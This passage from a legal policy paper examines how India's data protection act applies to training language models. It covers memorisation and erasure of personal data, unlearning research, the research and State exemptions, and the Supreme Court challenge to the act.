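*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper by the data protection authority of Hamburg, Germany, makes the best-known argument that models hold no personal data. It concluded that merely storing a model is not processing under European law, because a trained model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024). People still have rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and can ask the provider or operator to correct or delete them, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

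Hamburg is right that nobody can open a model and point to the parameters that hold a phone number, but that does not show that the model holds no personal data. A compressed patient list is still personal data, even though nobody can read it without the right software. Germany's federal regulator has since warned, in announcing a public consultation, that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

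In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advised regulators to decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant": that someone could extract the data directly from the model, and that a user could obtain it through queries, even by accident. Both assessments must consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. The developer has to show this with evidence, as IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* explains.

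Pythia would almost certainly fail that test, because Maricato extracted the contact details of 83 people or organisations from it for the price of a cheap phone. A model might pass if the passages it memorised all had probabilities near 10⁻²⁷.

Courts have split over a similar question in copyright law. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare a Munich court, which found that ChatGPT's model contained copies of song lyrics, with a London court, which found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs it was trained on. They expect American courts to find a copy only when the work is straightforward to extract. An Indian authority could borrow this approach but would not have to, because copyright law protects expression, while privacy law protects information about people.

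### The Indian definition applied to a model

The Act defines data as a "representation of information" in a form suitable for "processing by human beings or by automated means". Data is personal if it is about someone identifiable. Neither definition requires the data to be readable by a person or stored in one place. If a model reliably completes "call Dr Kulkarni on" with the right number, its parameters represent that number in a form that software can use.

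A developer would answer that the data must be "about an individual", and that the parameters taken together are not about any individual, since the same ones help to write recipes and court pleadings. This is close to Hamburg's reasoning, and it is convincing for the great majority of people in the training data, because the model cannot produce their details.

Unlike European law, the Act does not refer to means "reasonably likely" to be used. Read literally, it could cover a phone number that would take longer than the age of the universe to extract. The Board could avoid that result by asking, separately for each person, whether someone could extract the information with realistic effort. Under that test, on Maricato's figures, the Pythia model would hold the contact details from 83 of the 500 documents. Assessing each person separately also fits section 12, which gives each person a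 right over "her personal data", better than a single verdict on the whole model would.

This reading could burden anyone who downloads an open model. An Indian start-up that stores Pythia would be storing those contact details and might need a legal basis for each, without knowing whose they are. The public-data exclusion would exempt some of these details. The Board might still prefer Hamburg's view because it would leave the start-up responsible only for what its product displays.

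### Retraining, unlearning and filters

The surest way to remove someone's data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain the model from scratch. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) treats this as the gold standard but calls it prohibitively expensive for modern language models. The Hubble project's roughly twenty research models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, took 200,000 GPU-hours to train, which would cost ₹3 crore at ₹150 an hour.

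As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. A larger model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the figure that Wei and colleagues give for Llama 3, needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. On the A100 chips used for Hubble, running at 40% of their top speed, that would take roughly 14 million GPU-hours, or ₹210 crore. Newer chips would lower the cost, but no developer will spend close to that much to remove one chat.

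The bank is in a much better position because it can go back to the original model and repeat only the fine-tuning. If its 35,750 usable chats average 1,000 tokens and the model has 8 billion parameters, three passes through the data take about 12 GPU-hours and cost under ₹2,000. Testing the new model would take longer than training it. The bank could easily collect withdrawals of consent and retrain once a month.

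Machine unlearning adjusts a finished model instead of retraining it. One method is further training that penalises unwanted answers while rewarding the model for keeping its other abilities. This takes far less computing than full retraining, but recent tests cast doubt on how much information it removes.

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a small model about 200 fictitious authors and then used four methods to make it forget two of them. All four methods did well on the usual questions. The researchers then had a second model write and rewrite prompts designed to recover the facts, and 73% to 84% of the answers leaked something, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. They set a low threshold for counting an answer as a leak, and a manual check agreed with the automatic judge in only seven of ten cases. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but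 these measurement problems are unlikely to explain why unlearning reduced leaks so little.

The results on language are the most troubling for India. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) made a Llama 3 model unlearn invented facts in English. The model passed their test in English and in Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi written in Devanagari. Gupta and colleagues, however, found under 3% leakage when they asked plain questions in seven other languages, including Hindi. The two tests measure different things. Lizzo and Heck check whether the model behaves statistically like one that never saw the facts, so a failure does not prove that it will state them. A company that tests only in English would not know whether its model still reveals personal data in other languages.

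Unlearning can also remove too much. In the Hubble project, Wei and colleagues found that no method erased the chosen biographies without damaging the model's knowledge of similar ones. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared unlearned models with models retrained without the data and found traces that output tests had missed. Those traces may let someone recover the information with a little further training.

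An output filter blocks certain answers before they reach the user but leaves the model unchanged. It costs almost nothing per request and takes effect the same day. But it can miss a number spelled out in words or written in Devanagari numerals, and it does nothing once a developer has published the model's weights. The company also has to keep the number in some form so that the filter can recognise it, even though the person has asked for it to be erased.

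### One request for erasure

Suppose Farida, a tailor in Lucknow, ticks a box in June 2027 that lets a chatbot company train on her chats. She asks the chatbot in Hindi to draft a letter to her lender about a missed payment, and the letter ends with her mobile number. In September, the company trains a new 70-billion-parameter model on data that includes this chat. In March 2028, she withdraws her consent and asks the company to erase her data.

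The company must stop using the chat for training and tell its contractors to do the same. It keeps a locked copy until September 2028 because of the one-year rule and then deletes it. To find out whether the model holds her number, it gives the model the start of her letter 1,000 times. The number appears 40 times, and never after unrelated text. (These results are invented, as is the cost of unlearning below, which assumes 100 GPU-hours including tests.)

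| Option | Effect on Farida's number | Computing cost | Enough if models hold no personal data? | Enough if this model holds her number? |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Retrain without her chat | Removed | ₹210 crore | Yes, and more than she could demand | Yes |
| Unlearning | Harder to extract, possibly not in every script | ₹15,000 | Yes, if the chatbot stops showing it | Doubtful |
| Output filter | Usually blocked, but still in the model | Close to zero | Yes, if it works reliably | No |

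A sensible company would add the filter at once, try unlearning and test the result in both Hindi scripts, and leave her chat out of the training data for the next version, which it already planned to train. Her number would then disappear completely when the company retired the old model. Whether the law accepts that delay depends on how the Board reads "within a reasonable time" in section 6(6). Section 8(7), which requires erasure after consent is withdrawn, does not contain those words.

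### What the Board could order

If the company refuses, its grievance process may take up to 90 days before Farida can go to the Board. The Board then has six months to finish its inquiry but can extend the deadline by three months at a time. With an appeal, the case could easily last until the middle of 2029, and by then the company may no longer be using the model.

Section 27(2) lets the Board issue whatever directions it considers necessary, after a hearing and with written reasons. The Board could direct the company to delete the chat, test the model, install a filter or exclude her data from future training. Section 28(10) also allows interim orders during an inquiry, which would be the quickest way to get a filter. The wording could support an order to withdraw the whole model, but the company would argue that directions must serve the Board's listed functions, which are mainly to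 investigate and to impose penalties, and that destroying a ₹210 crore model over one phone number is disproportionate.

Farida might do better to treat a leak as a security failure. The Act defines a personal data breach to include "accidental disclosure" that compromises confidentiality, which arguably covers a chatbot giving her number to a stranger. The company would have to tell her and the Board without delay, and send the Board a fuller report within 72 hours. Section 27(1)(a) expressly allows the Board to order urgent remedies for a breach. The maximum penalty would rise from ₹50 crore, for failing to erase, to ₹250 crore if the company had not taken reasonable precautions.

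The duties to erase and the Board's power to enforce them start only in May 2027, so as of December 2026 no authority has applied them to a model. It is still unsettled whether a model's parameters can be personal data, how easy it would have to be to extract the data for them to qualify, and whether a company that has unlearned or filtered someone's data has erased it. Until the Board or a court decides, a developer's safest course is to keep personal data out of the training set, because that is the only step that works whatever they decide.

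## Research and the government's power to exempt developers

A developer may still have two ways to train lawfully if it lacks consent and its data is not public data that the Act excludes. It can argue that its training is research, which section 17(2)(b) exempts from the Act, or it can ask the government for an exemption. Section 17 takes effect with the Act's main duties in May 2027.

### What the research exemption requires

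The Act exempts processing that is "necessary for research, archiving or statistical purposes", according to the official text reproduced in DPDP Wiki's *Section 17*. The researcher must not use the personal data for "any decision specific to a Data Principal", and must follow standards set by the government. A researcher who meets these conditions is exempt from the whole Act, including its rules on consent, erasure and children. For example, the Act would not require such a researcher to get parental consent to study how teenagers talk to chatbots.

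Rule 16 of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's Rules places the standards in the Second Schedule. The researcher must take technical and organisational measures to ensure that:

- the processing is lawful
- its purpose is research, archiving or statistics
- it uses only the personal data that this purpose needs
- the researcher makes reasonable efforts to keep the data complete, accurate and consistent
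- the researcher keeps the data only for as long as the purpose or another law requires
- reasonable security safeguards protect the data
- whoever decides the purpose and means is accountable for meeting the standards.

The schedule also has a standard on informing people, but it applies only when the State processes data to provide benefits, licences and similar services. Rule 16 doesn't repeat the bar on decisions about individuals, but the bar still applies because a rule cannot widen an exemption in the Act.

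None of the standards requires researchers to have an ethics committee, remove names or get anyone's approval. The 2019 Bill was stricter, since it let a regulator exempt a class of research only if anonymous data would not serve the purpose and the work created no risk of significant harm. Under the Act, researchers decide for themselves whether they qualify, and the Board is likely to consider the question only if someone complains or data leaks.

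A researcher who breaks a standard loses the exemption, and the rest of the Act then applies. A university that left patient records on an open server could face the ₹250 crore security penalty for a project it thought was exempt. Because processing must be lawful, a researcher who gets around a login to scrape data may breach the Information Technology Act and lose the exemption.

### Whether commercial training is research

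Neither the Act nor the Rules defines research or limits it to universities. Companies do research in the ordinary sense of the word, for example when they test whether a new training method reduces a model's errors. A developer can also rely on "statistical purposes", since training estimates a model's parameters from many people's text without making decisions about any of them. Parliament could have limited this exemption to certain bodies, as it did for security agencies in the preceding clause.

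In BioSpectrum's *Can DPDPA's Research Exemption Power Private Sector Breakthroughs?* (2025), the lawyers Goutam Bhattacharyya and Aman Varma predicted that the Rules would exclude companies by limiting the exemption to non-commercial research or research in the public interest. They cited the Biological Diversity Act, 2002, which makes allowance for non-commercial research. The final Rules, published six weeks later, contain no such limit. Bhattacharyya and Varma also argued that drug companies' research is too closely tied to business decisions to qualify, but the DPDPA bars only decisions about a particular person, not decisions about which drug to develop.

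The case against the developer is stronger once training ends. A medical study usually produces averages, and the researchers can then delete the patients' records. Training produces a model that may still be able to output a patient's phone number, and the developer may sell access to that model for years. If the model contains the number, keeping it after the experiment ends is hard to reconcile with the standard on retention. Most experiments on training methods don't need real phone numbers.

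Reuse is a further problem because running a chatbot for paying customers is not research, even if the company studies how they use it. And if every statistical use of data qualified for the exemption, a shopping site could analyse all its customers' purchases without consent as long as it singled nobody out. A court is unlikely to read an exemption from the whole Act so broadly that little remains of the consent rule.

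The bar on decisions is harder to interpret. It refers to a decision about "a" data principal, who need not be the person whose data the researcher used. If a hospital trains a model on old X-rays and a doctor uses the model to diagnose tuberculosis in a new patient, the old X-rays have arguably contributed to a decision about that patient. On that reading, hardly any useful medical model could rely on the exemption. On a narrower reading, the doctor bases the decision on the new patient's X-ray and the finished model, and the hospital used the old X-rays only to build the model.

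The narrower reading seems better, because research of every kind eventually guides decisions about somebody. A study of old records that links a drug to strokes, for example, will change what doctors prescribe. The words "is not to be used" also suggest that the researcher's plans matter. If a university publishes a model under a licence that forbids its use in hiring, and a recruiter ignores the licence, the university should not lose its exemption.

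A company can therefore probably use the exemption for real experiments, but not for building or running a product. Calling a web crawl an archive would not help the company much, because Bhattacharyya and Varma take archiving to mean preserving material of lasting public value. A public library of old web pages might qualify, but a developer that copies those pages to train a chatbot is not archiving them.

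### A university model, a product and a credit score

A state university in Hyderabad might train a language model on news reports, forum posts and scanned letters to study how such models handle sentences that mix Telugu and English, and let only researchers use it. The research exemption is meant for this kind of work, provided the university secures the text and removes details it doesn't need, such as account numbers. The university doesn't need consent from the people named in the letters. They can still rely on the constitutional right to privacy because the university is part of the State, and a court could ask which law authorises the project.

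Two years later, a start-up owned by the professors sells the same model as a writing assistant. If the training really was for research, the sale does not make that training unlawful. But the start-up now stores and runs the model for a commercial purpose. If users can get the model to produce the address of someone named in a letter, the start-up is processing her data and needs her consent or a legitimate use.

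If nobody can extract personal data from the model, the Act probably does not apply to it, and the start-up has a product built on data it could not have used itself. The Board could limit this route by examining the university's original purpose. A grant application that promised a commercial launch would be good evidence that the university was building a product from the start.

A lender trains the third model on the files of 200,000 former borrowers to predict who will repay. Publishing a finding that vegetable sellers repay more reliably than office workers would be a statistical use, but scoring loan applicants is not, because the lender uses each applicant's data to make a decision about that applicant.

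The former borrowers' files are harder to decide. The lender can't use them under the exemption at all if the bar is read literally. On the narrower reading, it has a problem whenever a former borrower applies again. If one in ten does, a model trained on their files will help decide the applications of 20,000 people. The lender would fail the purpose test on either reading, because its aim is to run its business.

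The lender might also rely on section 17(1)(f), which lifts the consent rules for finding out about the finances of someone who has defaulted on a loan from a financial institution. That would not cover borrowers who repaid, or a model meant to predict other people's behaviour. The lender needs the former borrowers' consent, or data from which nobody can identify them.

### Exemptions for startups and for any other company

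Section 17(3) lets the central government exempt certain data fiduciaries, "including startups", from some duties, taking into account the volume and nature of the data they process. A startup must be a company or partnership incorporated in India that the responsible government department has recognised as a startup. A recognised startup is exempt only if the government also issues a notification.

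The government's power to exempt developers would do little to help them train AI. The government could lift the duty to give notice but not the need for consent or a legitimate use, so the exemption would not help a startup get training data if it has no users to ask for consent. Lifting the notice duty also creates a difficulty, because consent covers only the purpose stated in the notice. The exemption would lift the general duty to erase data as well, but people could still request erasure under section 12.

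Section 17(5) is far broader. It lets the government declare that "any provision of this Act" does not apply to a company or class of companies, for whatever period it chooses. One notification could remove the consent requirement for AI developers. The 2019 Bill instead proposed a "sandbox" in which a regulator could relax some rules for companies testing AI and other new technology.

| | Section 17(3) | Section 17(5) | Sandbox in the 2019 Bill |
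|---|---|---|---|
| Who could benefit | Certain data fiduciaries, including startups | Any data fiduciary | Companies the regulator accepted |
| What it could lift | Notice, accuracy, general erasure duty, access, extra duties of significant data fiduciaries | Anything in the Act | Some limits on purpose, collection and retention |
| Stated criteria | Volume and nature of the data | None | Innovation in the public interest, with safeguards |
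| Time limit | None | Government must act within five years, but can choose the length | 36 months in total |

The five-year period in section 17(5) runs from the day the section takes effect, so the government has until May 2032 to issue exemptions. Because the section does not cap their length, an exemption issued in April 2032 could last until 2042. Parliament might not examine such an exemption, since section 41 requires the government to lay rules and certain notifications before both houses, but not notifications under section 17.

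Section 17(5) is broad enough to allow the exemption that IAMAI requested for training and fine-tuning. The government would have to draft it carefully, because the section lets it exempt companies and does not mention activities. An exemption for "AI developers" could also free them from the Act when they handle customers' payment records. A safer exemption would lift only the consent requirement, only for training, and leave the security duties in place.

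A court could still strike the exemption down. Article 14 of the Constitution forbids arbitrary State action, and a notification that exempted the largest chatbot companies from the consent requirement without giving reasons would be easy to challenge. An exemption from the Act also would not protect a developer from claims for copyright infringement or unauthorised access to a computer.

### What the AI Governance Guidelines left open

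The government has published its own list of questions about AI and the Act in the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). A committee set up by the ministry produced these non-binding guidelines in November 2025. The committee thought that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that India did not need a separate AI law at that stage.

On training, the committee wrote that the Act governs the use of personal data "without user consent to train AI models". This identifies the relevant law without explaining what it allows. The committee then listed several unresolved issues:

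- how far the exemption for publicly available data covers training
- whether limits on collection and purpose are compatible with how modern AI systems work
- what consent managers could do when AI systems use data
- how far the research and legitimate-use exceptions cover AI development.

The committee called these issues central to AI governance and said some might require legislation. It asked a proposed AI Governance Group to review them in detail. It also recommended considering targeted amendments to data protection law to encourage innovation, but suggested people might need new rights too, such as a right to move their data between services. The final Rules, published the same month, set the standards for research but did not settle how any of the exceptions apply to training.

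By April 2026 the government had formed an AI Governance and Economic Group. *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reports that officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework for AI companies, including developers of language models. The framework would include regulatory sandboxes. The 2025 committee had also wanted sandboxes, offering companies "reasonable legal immunities" if they published what they tested and what risks they found. The government could use section 17(5) to grant immunity from the Act, and a short exemption on those terms would be much easier to defend in court than a general exemption for training.

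In October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month. He named safety, deepfakes and skills as priorities (IANS, *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month*, 2026), so the paper may not deal with training data. Two weeks later he said that AI's risks now warranted a law (EconoTimes, *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks*, 2026). The paper was still delayed on 6 December, and the ministry cited developments in advanced AI models (Hindustan Times, *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The government does not appear to have proposed amending the Act for AI training by then.

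### Training without handing over the data

The ministry has made more progress on a technical scheme, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA) for AI Training. It launched a handbook for the scheme on 31 October 2026, according to Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure data sharing for AI training* (2026). The draft framework is meant to let startups, researchers and companies train models on data held by hospitals, banks and public agencies (Abrar, *India's DEPA Framework*, 2026).

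An earlier version of DEPA lets people share their financial records by giving electronic permission. In the training version, a hospital and a developer would agree on the permitted uses in a machine-readable contract. The model would train inside a secure computing environment, so the developer would not see the raw records. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, would limit how much any one patient's records could affect the result.

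Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one patient's records. A training method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without a woman's records has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing her diagnosis in reply to some prompt. Adding her records can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, and about 3,000 in a million if ε is 8. A promise of differential privacy therefore means little without the value of ε, and neither the Act nor the Rules set a value. Methods used in practice also usually allow a small chance that the limit fails.

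DEPA does not give anyone a legal basis for training. A hospital that runs a developer's program on its records is processing them, so it still needs the patients' consent or the research exemption. The scheme would make that exemption easier to use, because the secure environment helps to meet the security standard and a low ε leaves little about any patient in the model. The bar on decisions about individuals would still apply to the lender.

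The 2025 committee warned that privacy technology can make models perform worse, and that DEPA has little control over how people use a model after training. Abrar reports the framework's estimate that it could add $500 billion in value to the economy by 2030. The pilots in finance and healthcare were still being planned, so there is little evidence yet for that figure.

### AIKosh and publicly funded models

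The government also supplies data and money to developers through its IndiaAI Mission. Its dataset platform, AIKosh, held 1,500 datasets and 217 models from 34 organisations on 31 August 2025, according to the *India AI Governance Guidelines*. Contributors control who may use their data and how.

Little of this documentation deals with personal data. The committee did not report how many of the datasets contain personal data or how contributors check for it. It said that India must develop frameworks for sharing anonymised data, which suggests that the existing frameworks were incomplete.

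A contributor's permission to use a dataset does not replace the consent of the people whose data it contains. If a state transport department uploads ticket records with passengers' phone numbers and lets a startup train on them, then from May 2027 the startup will need its own legal basis for doing so. Deleting the phone numbers may not be enough, because a regular journey could still identify a passenger.

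The mission was also supporting four startups to build Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt. It funds up to 25% of their computing costs, giving 40% of that funding as grants and 60% in exchange for equity. On a computing bill of ₹100 crore, a startup could receive a grant of ₹10 crore and sell shares to the government for ₹15 crore. That stake is unlikely to give the government enough control to make the startup part of the State, so the constitutional right would bind the ministry more clearly than the startup.

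Public money does not exempt these startups from the Act either. The research exemption is a poor fit because they are building models for wide use. The guidelines set out the funding terms but not what data the startups train on. The government could find out without amending the Act by making funding conditional on each startup publishing its data sources and its legal basis for using them.

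## The State's exemptions and the challenge in the Supreme Court

Private developers have to fit their training into the research exemption or ask the government for an exemption of their own. Public bodies rarely need to do either, because the Act gives them separate grounds for using personal data without consent and lifts some of the duties that a company in the same position would still have. These provisions take effect in May 2027, but opponents challenged them in the Supreme Court in February 2026.

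"The State" has its constitutional meaning here, so the provisions cover municipalities, public universities and nationalised banks as well as ministries and police forces.

### Benefits, licences and legal functions

Section 7(b), as published on India Code, lets a public body use personal data without fresh consent to provide a subsidy, benefit, service, certificate, licence or permit. Either the person must have already consented to the State using her data for such a purpose, or the data must come from a government database that the central government has notified. In the Act's illustration, a pregnant woman signs up for a maternity programme, and the government may then use her data to check whether she qualifies for other benefits. Her consent to one scheme therefore covers many others, including schemes that other offices run.

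Rule 5 extends this to anything the State provides under a law or policy or with public funds. The public body must follow the Second Schedule, which requires it to tell the person about the processing and use only the data it needs. It must also keep the data secure, report breaches and answer grievances. The accuracy duty in section 8(3) also applies if the body uses the data to make a decision about the person.

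If a state food department's software for finding duplicate ration cards wrongly flags a family's card, the family can rely on the accuracy duty. Their right to have the record corrected is less certain, because section 12 covers only data used with consent, and the department may have taken the family's data from a notified database. They can still file a grievance and then go to the Board.

Training the software is harder to fit within section 7(b), which covers providing a benefit "to the Data Principal". A department that trains a model on old files to catch fraud in new applications provides no benefit to the people in the old files. The department would do better to rely on section 7(c), which covers the State's performance of "any function under any law" and does not require earlier consent, a notified database or compliance with the Second Schedule.

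If section 7(c) also covers welfare schemes, a department can avoid the conditions in section 7(b) whenever the scheme is based on a statute. A court could prevent this by applying the usual principle that a specific provision prevails over a general one. The department would then have to rely on section 7(b) for benefits, and its legal basis for training the model would be doubtful.

### Keeping data indefinitely

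Under section 17(4), public bodies do not have to erase data when its purpose ends or when the person it describes asks them to. They can also refuse to correct data they are not using to make a decision that affects that person. Training a model usually involves no decision about the people in the training data. A public hospital could therefore leave a wrong diagnosis in its training set, even if it had to correct the same diagnosis in the file its doctors use.

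The section also spares public bodies most of the difficulty of removing data from a finished model. If Farida, the tailor in Lucknow, had used a state government's chatbot instead of a company's, she could still withdraw her consent and make the government stop processing her chat. But the government would not have to erase the chat, and her withdrawal would give it little reason to retrain the model.

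The argument that storage counts as processing is unlikely to help her here, because accepting it would leave section 17(4) with almost no effect when the State relies on consent. The Second Schedule still limits how long the State may keep data that it uses under section 7(b).

### Crime and other breaches of the law

The police can use the exemption in section 17(1)(c) for most of their work, and a bank can use it to train a fraud detector without consent. Police relying on it need neither consent nor a legitimate use. They have no duty under the Act to keep data accurate, report breaches or erase anything, and the people whose data they process lose all their rights under Chapter III, including access and correction. The police must still take reasonable security precautions, and they remain responsible for what their contractors do.

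The exemption extends beyond crime to any "contravention of any law". A city could use software to search electricity bills and satellite images for unlicensed house extensions. If the software matched a bill to the wrong owner, the Act would give that owner no right to have the error corrected.

Section 17(1)(c) requires only that the processing be "in the interest of" enforcing the law, whereas the neighbouring exemptions for legal claims and for regulators require it to be "necessary". The Act would therefore not require a police force to show that it needed ten years of complaints, rather than two, to train a model. The force might still have to show this in a constitutional case, because necessity is part of the proportionality test.

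### Agencies that the government can exempt completely

Section 17(2)(a) lets the central government exempt named public bodies from the Act. The grounds are India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the State, friendly relations with other countries, public order, and preventing incitement to certain related offences. An exempt body does not even have to keep data secure, which the police must still do under section 17(1)(c).

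The wording leaves it unclear whether these grounds limit which agencies the government can exempt or which uses of data are exempt. If they limit only the choice of agency, the government could exempt an intelligence agency for security reasons, and the exemption would cover even its canteen accounts. The narrower reading, under which a use of data is exempt only if it serves one of the listed interests, better suits an exception to a law that protects a fundamental right.

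The section also exempts the central government's processing, for any purpose, of data that an exempt agency passes to it. If such an agency gave its files on protesters to the income tax department, the department could train an audit model on them outside the Act. A state government that received the same files would not have this exemption.

Earlier drafts placed conditions on the State's exemptions that the Act does not require. The 2018 draft allowed processing for State security only under a law made by Parliament, and only if the processing was necessary and proportionate. The 2019 Bill let the government exempt an agency by order, but the government had to record its reasons and the agency had to comply with prescribed safeguards and oversight.

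### Demands for data from companies

Section 36 lets the central government require any data fiduciary or intermediary, such as an internet provider, to supply information "for the purposes of this Act". Rule 23 and the Seventh Schedule list what those purposes are:

- using personal data for India's sovereignty, integrity or security
- performing a function, or meeting a duty to disclose information, under any law
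- deciding whether to designate a company as a significant data fiduciary.

Officials could use the last of these to ask an AI developer how much personal data its training set contains, which is the kind of information they need for a sensible designation. The security purpose is more intrusive. If a reporter pastes a leaked file into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the government could demand the chat from the company. If telling the reporter about the demand is likely to harm India's sovereignty, integrity or security, rule 23(2) forbids the company from doing so without the authorised officer's permission.

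The government already has a similar power under section 69 of the Information Technology Act, which covers intercepting and decrypting information. Under that section, officials must record their reasons, a home secretary normally has to approve the order, and a committee reviews it. Section 36 and rule 23 require no equivalent review and set no minimum rank for the officer who makes a security demand.

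| Provision | Duties or rights that fall away | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 7(b), benefits and licences | Consent and the notice that goes with it | Accuracy, security, breach reports, grievances, Second Schedule |
| 7(c), legal functions and security | Consent and the notice that goes with it | Accuracy for decisions, security, breach reports, grievances |
| 17(1)(c), offences and contraventions | Legal basis, accuracy, breach reports, erasure, children's rules, individual rights, limits on transfers abroad | Security, responsibility for contractors |
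| 17(2)(a), notified agencies | The whole Act | The Constitution and other laws |
| 17(4), any public body | Erasure, and correction where no decision affects the person | All other duties, unless another exemption applies |
| 36, demands for information | Telling the person, if rule 23(2) requires secrecy | The company's accuracy and security duties |

### Nayak's petition and the cases joined to it

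Venkatesh Nayak, a right-to-information activist, filed the lead case, *Venkatesh Nayak v. Union of India*, on 2 February 2026. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Constitutionality of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2026), he challenges sections 17(1)(c), 17(2), 33(1), 36 and 44(3) of the Act, and rules 17 and 23(2). Nayak argues that they violate the Constitution's guarantees of equality (Article 14), free expression (Article 19(1)(a)), and life and personal liberty (Article 21).

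Fox Mandal lists the petitions the Court is hearing with it. The Reporters' Collective, a news organisation, objects to section 36 and to the lack of an exemption for journalism. The National Campaign for People's Right to Information focuses on the change to the Right to Information Act. Geeta Seshu's petition is broader and covers the State's data processing in general, the Board's independence, surveillance, and the loss of any right to compensation. At least three more petitions have joined these.

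Nayak's list leaves out sections 7 and 17(4). If he won on every point and the other petitions failed, section 7(c) would still let a ministry train models on its records without consent, and the ministry could keep those records for as long as it liked. Seshu's petition might cover those provisions, because it challenges the State's processing itself as well as the exemptions.

Nayak does not challenge the public-data exclusion, which developers depend on most. The Court may still address it. Bawa (2026), in *'Interesting Question Is What's Public Data & Personal Data?'*, reported that when the judges issued notice on a further petition on 12 March, they said they would examine what counts as public and what counts as private data.

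### The exemptions under the proportionality test

Parliament passed the exemptions, so they easily meet the basic requirement that a law exist. The petitioners say the law leaves too much undecided. Section 33(1) allows penalties only for a "significant" breach without defining the word, and they argue that section 36 lets the government ask for any information. The argument about section 36 is somewhat overstated, because the Seventh Schedule lists the purposes for which the government can ask. But one of those purposes, "any function under any law", is so wide that the list excludes very little.

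The challengers also have difficulty denying that the exemptions have a legitimate aim, since security and crime prevention plainly qualify. The aim is weaker for the minor contraventions that section 17(1)(c) also covers, such as unlicensed house extensions. A court could uphold the section for serious offences but not for minor ones.

On suitability, Fox Mandal reports the argument that a blanket exemption for State bodies has no reasonable connection with the Act's objects. (The firm cites section 17(2)(b), the research exemption, but the argument concerns section 17(2)(a).) The argument is too broad, because an agency that had to give a suspect notice and access to her file could hardly investigate her. But exempting the agency from the duty to keep her file secure seems to serve no purpose.

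That duty also bears on whether less intrusive means were available. The police have to keep data secure under section 17(1)(c), which suggests that intelligence agencies could too. The petitioners can also point to the 2019 Bill, which would have required written reasons and oversight. The government would have to explain why those conditions would have made the exemption unworkable.

When the Court weighs harm against benefit, the government's best reply is that an exemption from the Act does not authorise surveillance. An agency that wants to read messages or scrape profiles still needs a power under another law, and people can challenge that law or the way the agency uses it. The petitioners say the exemptions still enable disproportionate surveillance, because agencies can collect, keep and share data without any objective scrutiny. Both points have force, since the exemption may not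 start the surveillance but does remove duties that would otherwise limit what an agency does with the data it collects, such as feeding it into an AI model.

The government's reply does not answer the challenge to section 36, because that section gives officials a power. The petitioners' complaint about safeguards is also strongest there. They object that the section provides no appeal or review, and that rule 23(2) lets the government keep the affected person from finding out that officials have used the power. They rely on *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* (2020), in which the Court required the government to publish its orders suspending internet access so that people could challenge them.

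The Aadhaar judgment supports the petitioners more directly, because the majority would not let a joint secretary alone authorise disclosures for national security. Rule 23, by contrast, lets the head of an exempt agency choose the officer who demands information.

If the Court agrees with the petitioners, it may add safeguards instead of striking the provisions down. It did this for phone tapping in *People's Union for Civil Liberties v. Union of India* (1996), where it left the government's power in place but required an order from a home secretary and review by a committee. Similar conditions on section 36 would let officials keep demanding chat logs, but only with a senior officer's approval and a written record that someone else could review.

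### Who controls the Data Protection Board

A complaint under the Act about a government AI system would go to the Board, whose members the government appoints. Under Rule 17, one committee selects candidates for chairperson and another selects candidates for the other seats. The Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, leads the first committee, which also includes two other top officials and two outside experts. The second has two officials and two experts. The central government picks the experts on both committees and makes the final appointments to the Board.

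The petitioners argue that this violates the separation of powers, because the central government is likely to appear before the Board as a party. Other parts of the Act support their case. The government can remove a member after a hearing, must approve the appointment of the Board's staff, and can demand information from the Board under section 36. A member who wants a second two-year term must also ask the government for it.

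The Supreme Court has repeatedly objected to similar arrangements for tribunals. Rule 17 would fail the standard the Court set in *Madras Bar Association v. Union of India* (2020), which required five-year terms for members and selection committees led by the Chief Justice of India or a nominee, who would have a casting vote.

The government can answer that the Board is a regulator and that a tribunal hears appeals from its decisions. The government could also cite the Court's 2013 decision in *Union of India v. Namit Sharma*, which accepted that information commissioners need not be judges because they perform administrative functions. But the Board has court-like powers and can impose large penalties, which makes it more like a tribunal than an information commission.

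A fine from even an independent Board would have little effect on a central ministry, because the money would go to the same government fund that pays for the ministry. A direction to stop using a faulty model would matter more, but officials would find it easier to refuse one from a Board whose members depend on the government for reappointment.

### The hearings, and how many judges

| Date in 2026 | Bench | What happened |
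|---|---|---|
| 16 February | Chief Justice Surya Kant, Justices Bagchi and Pancholi | Notice to the government on the first three petitions, no stay, reference to a larger bench |
| 12 March | Three judges, led by the Chief Justice | Notice on a further petition |
| 7 August | Chief Justice Surya Kant, Justices Bagchi and Mohana | Petitioners' arguments on journalism and the right to information |
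| 27 October | The same three judges | Notice on the news publishers' petition |
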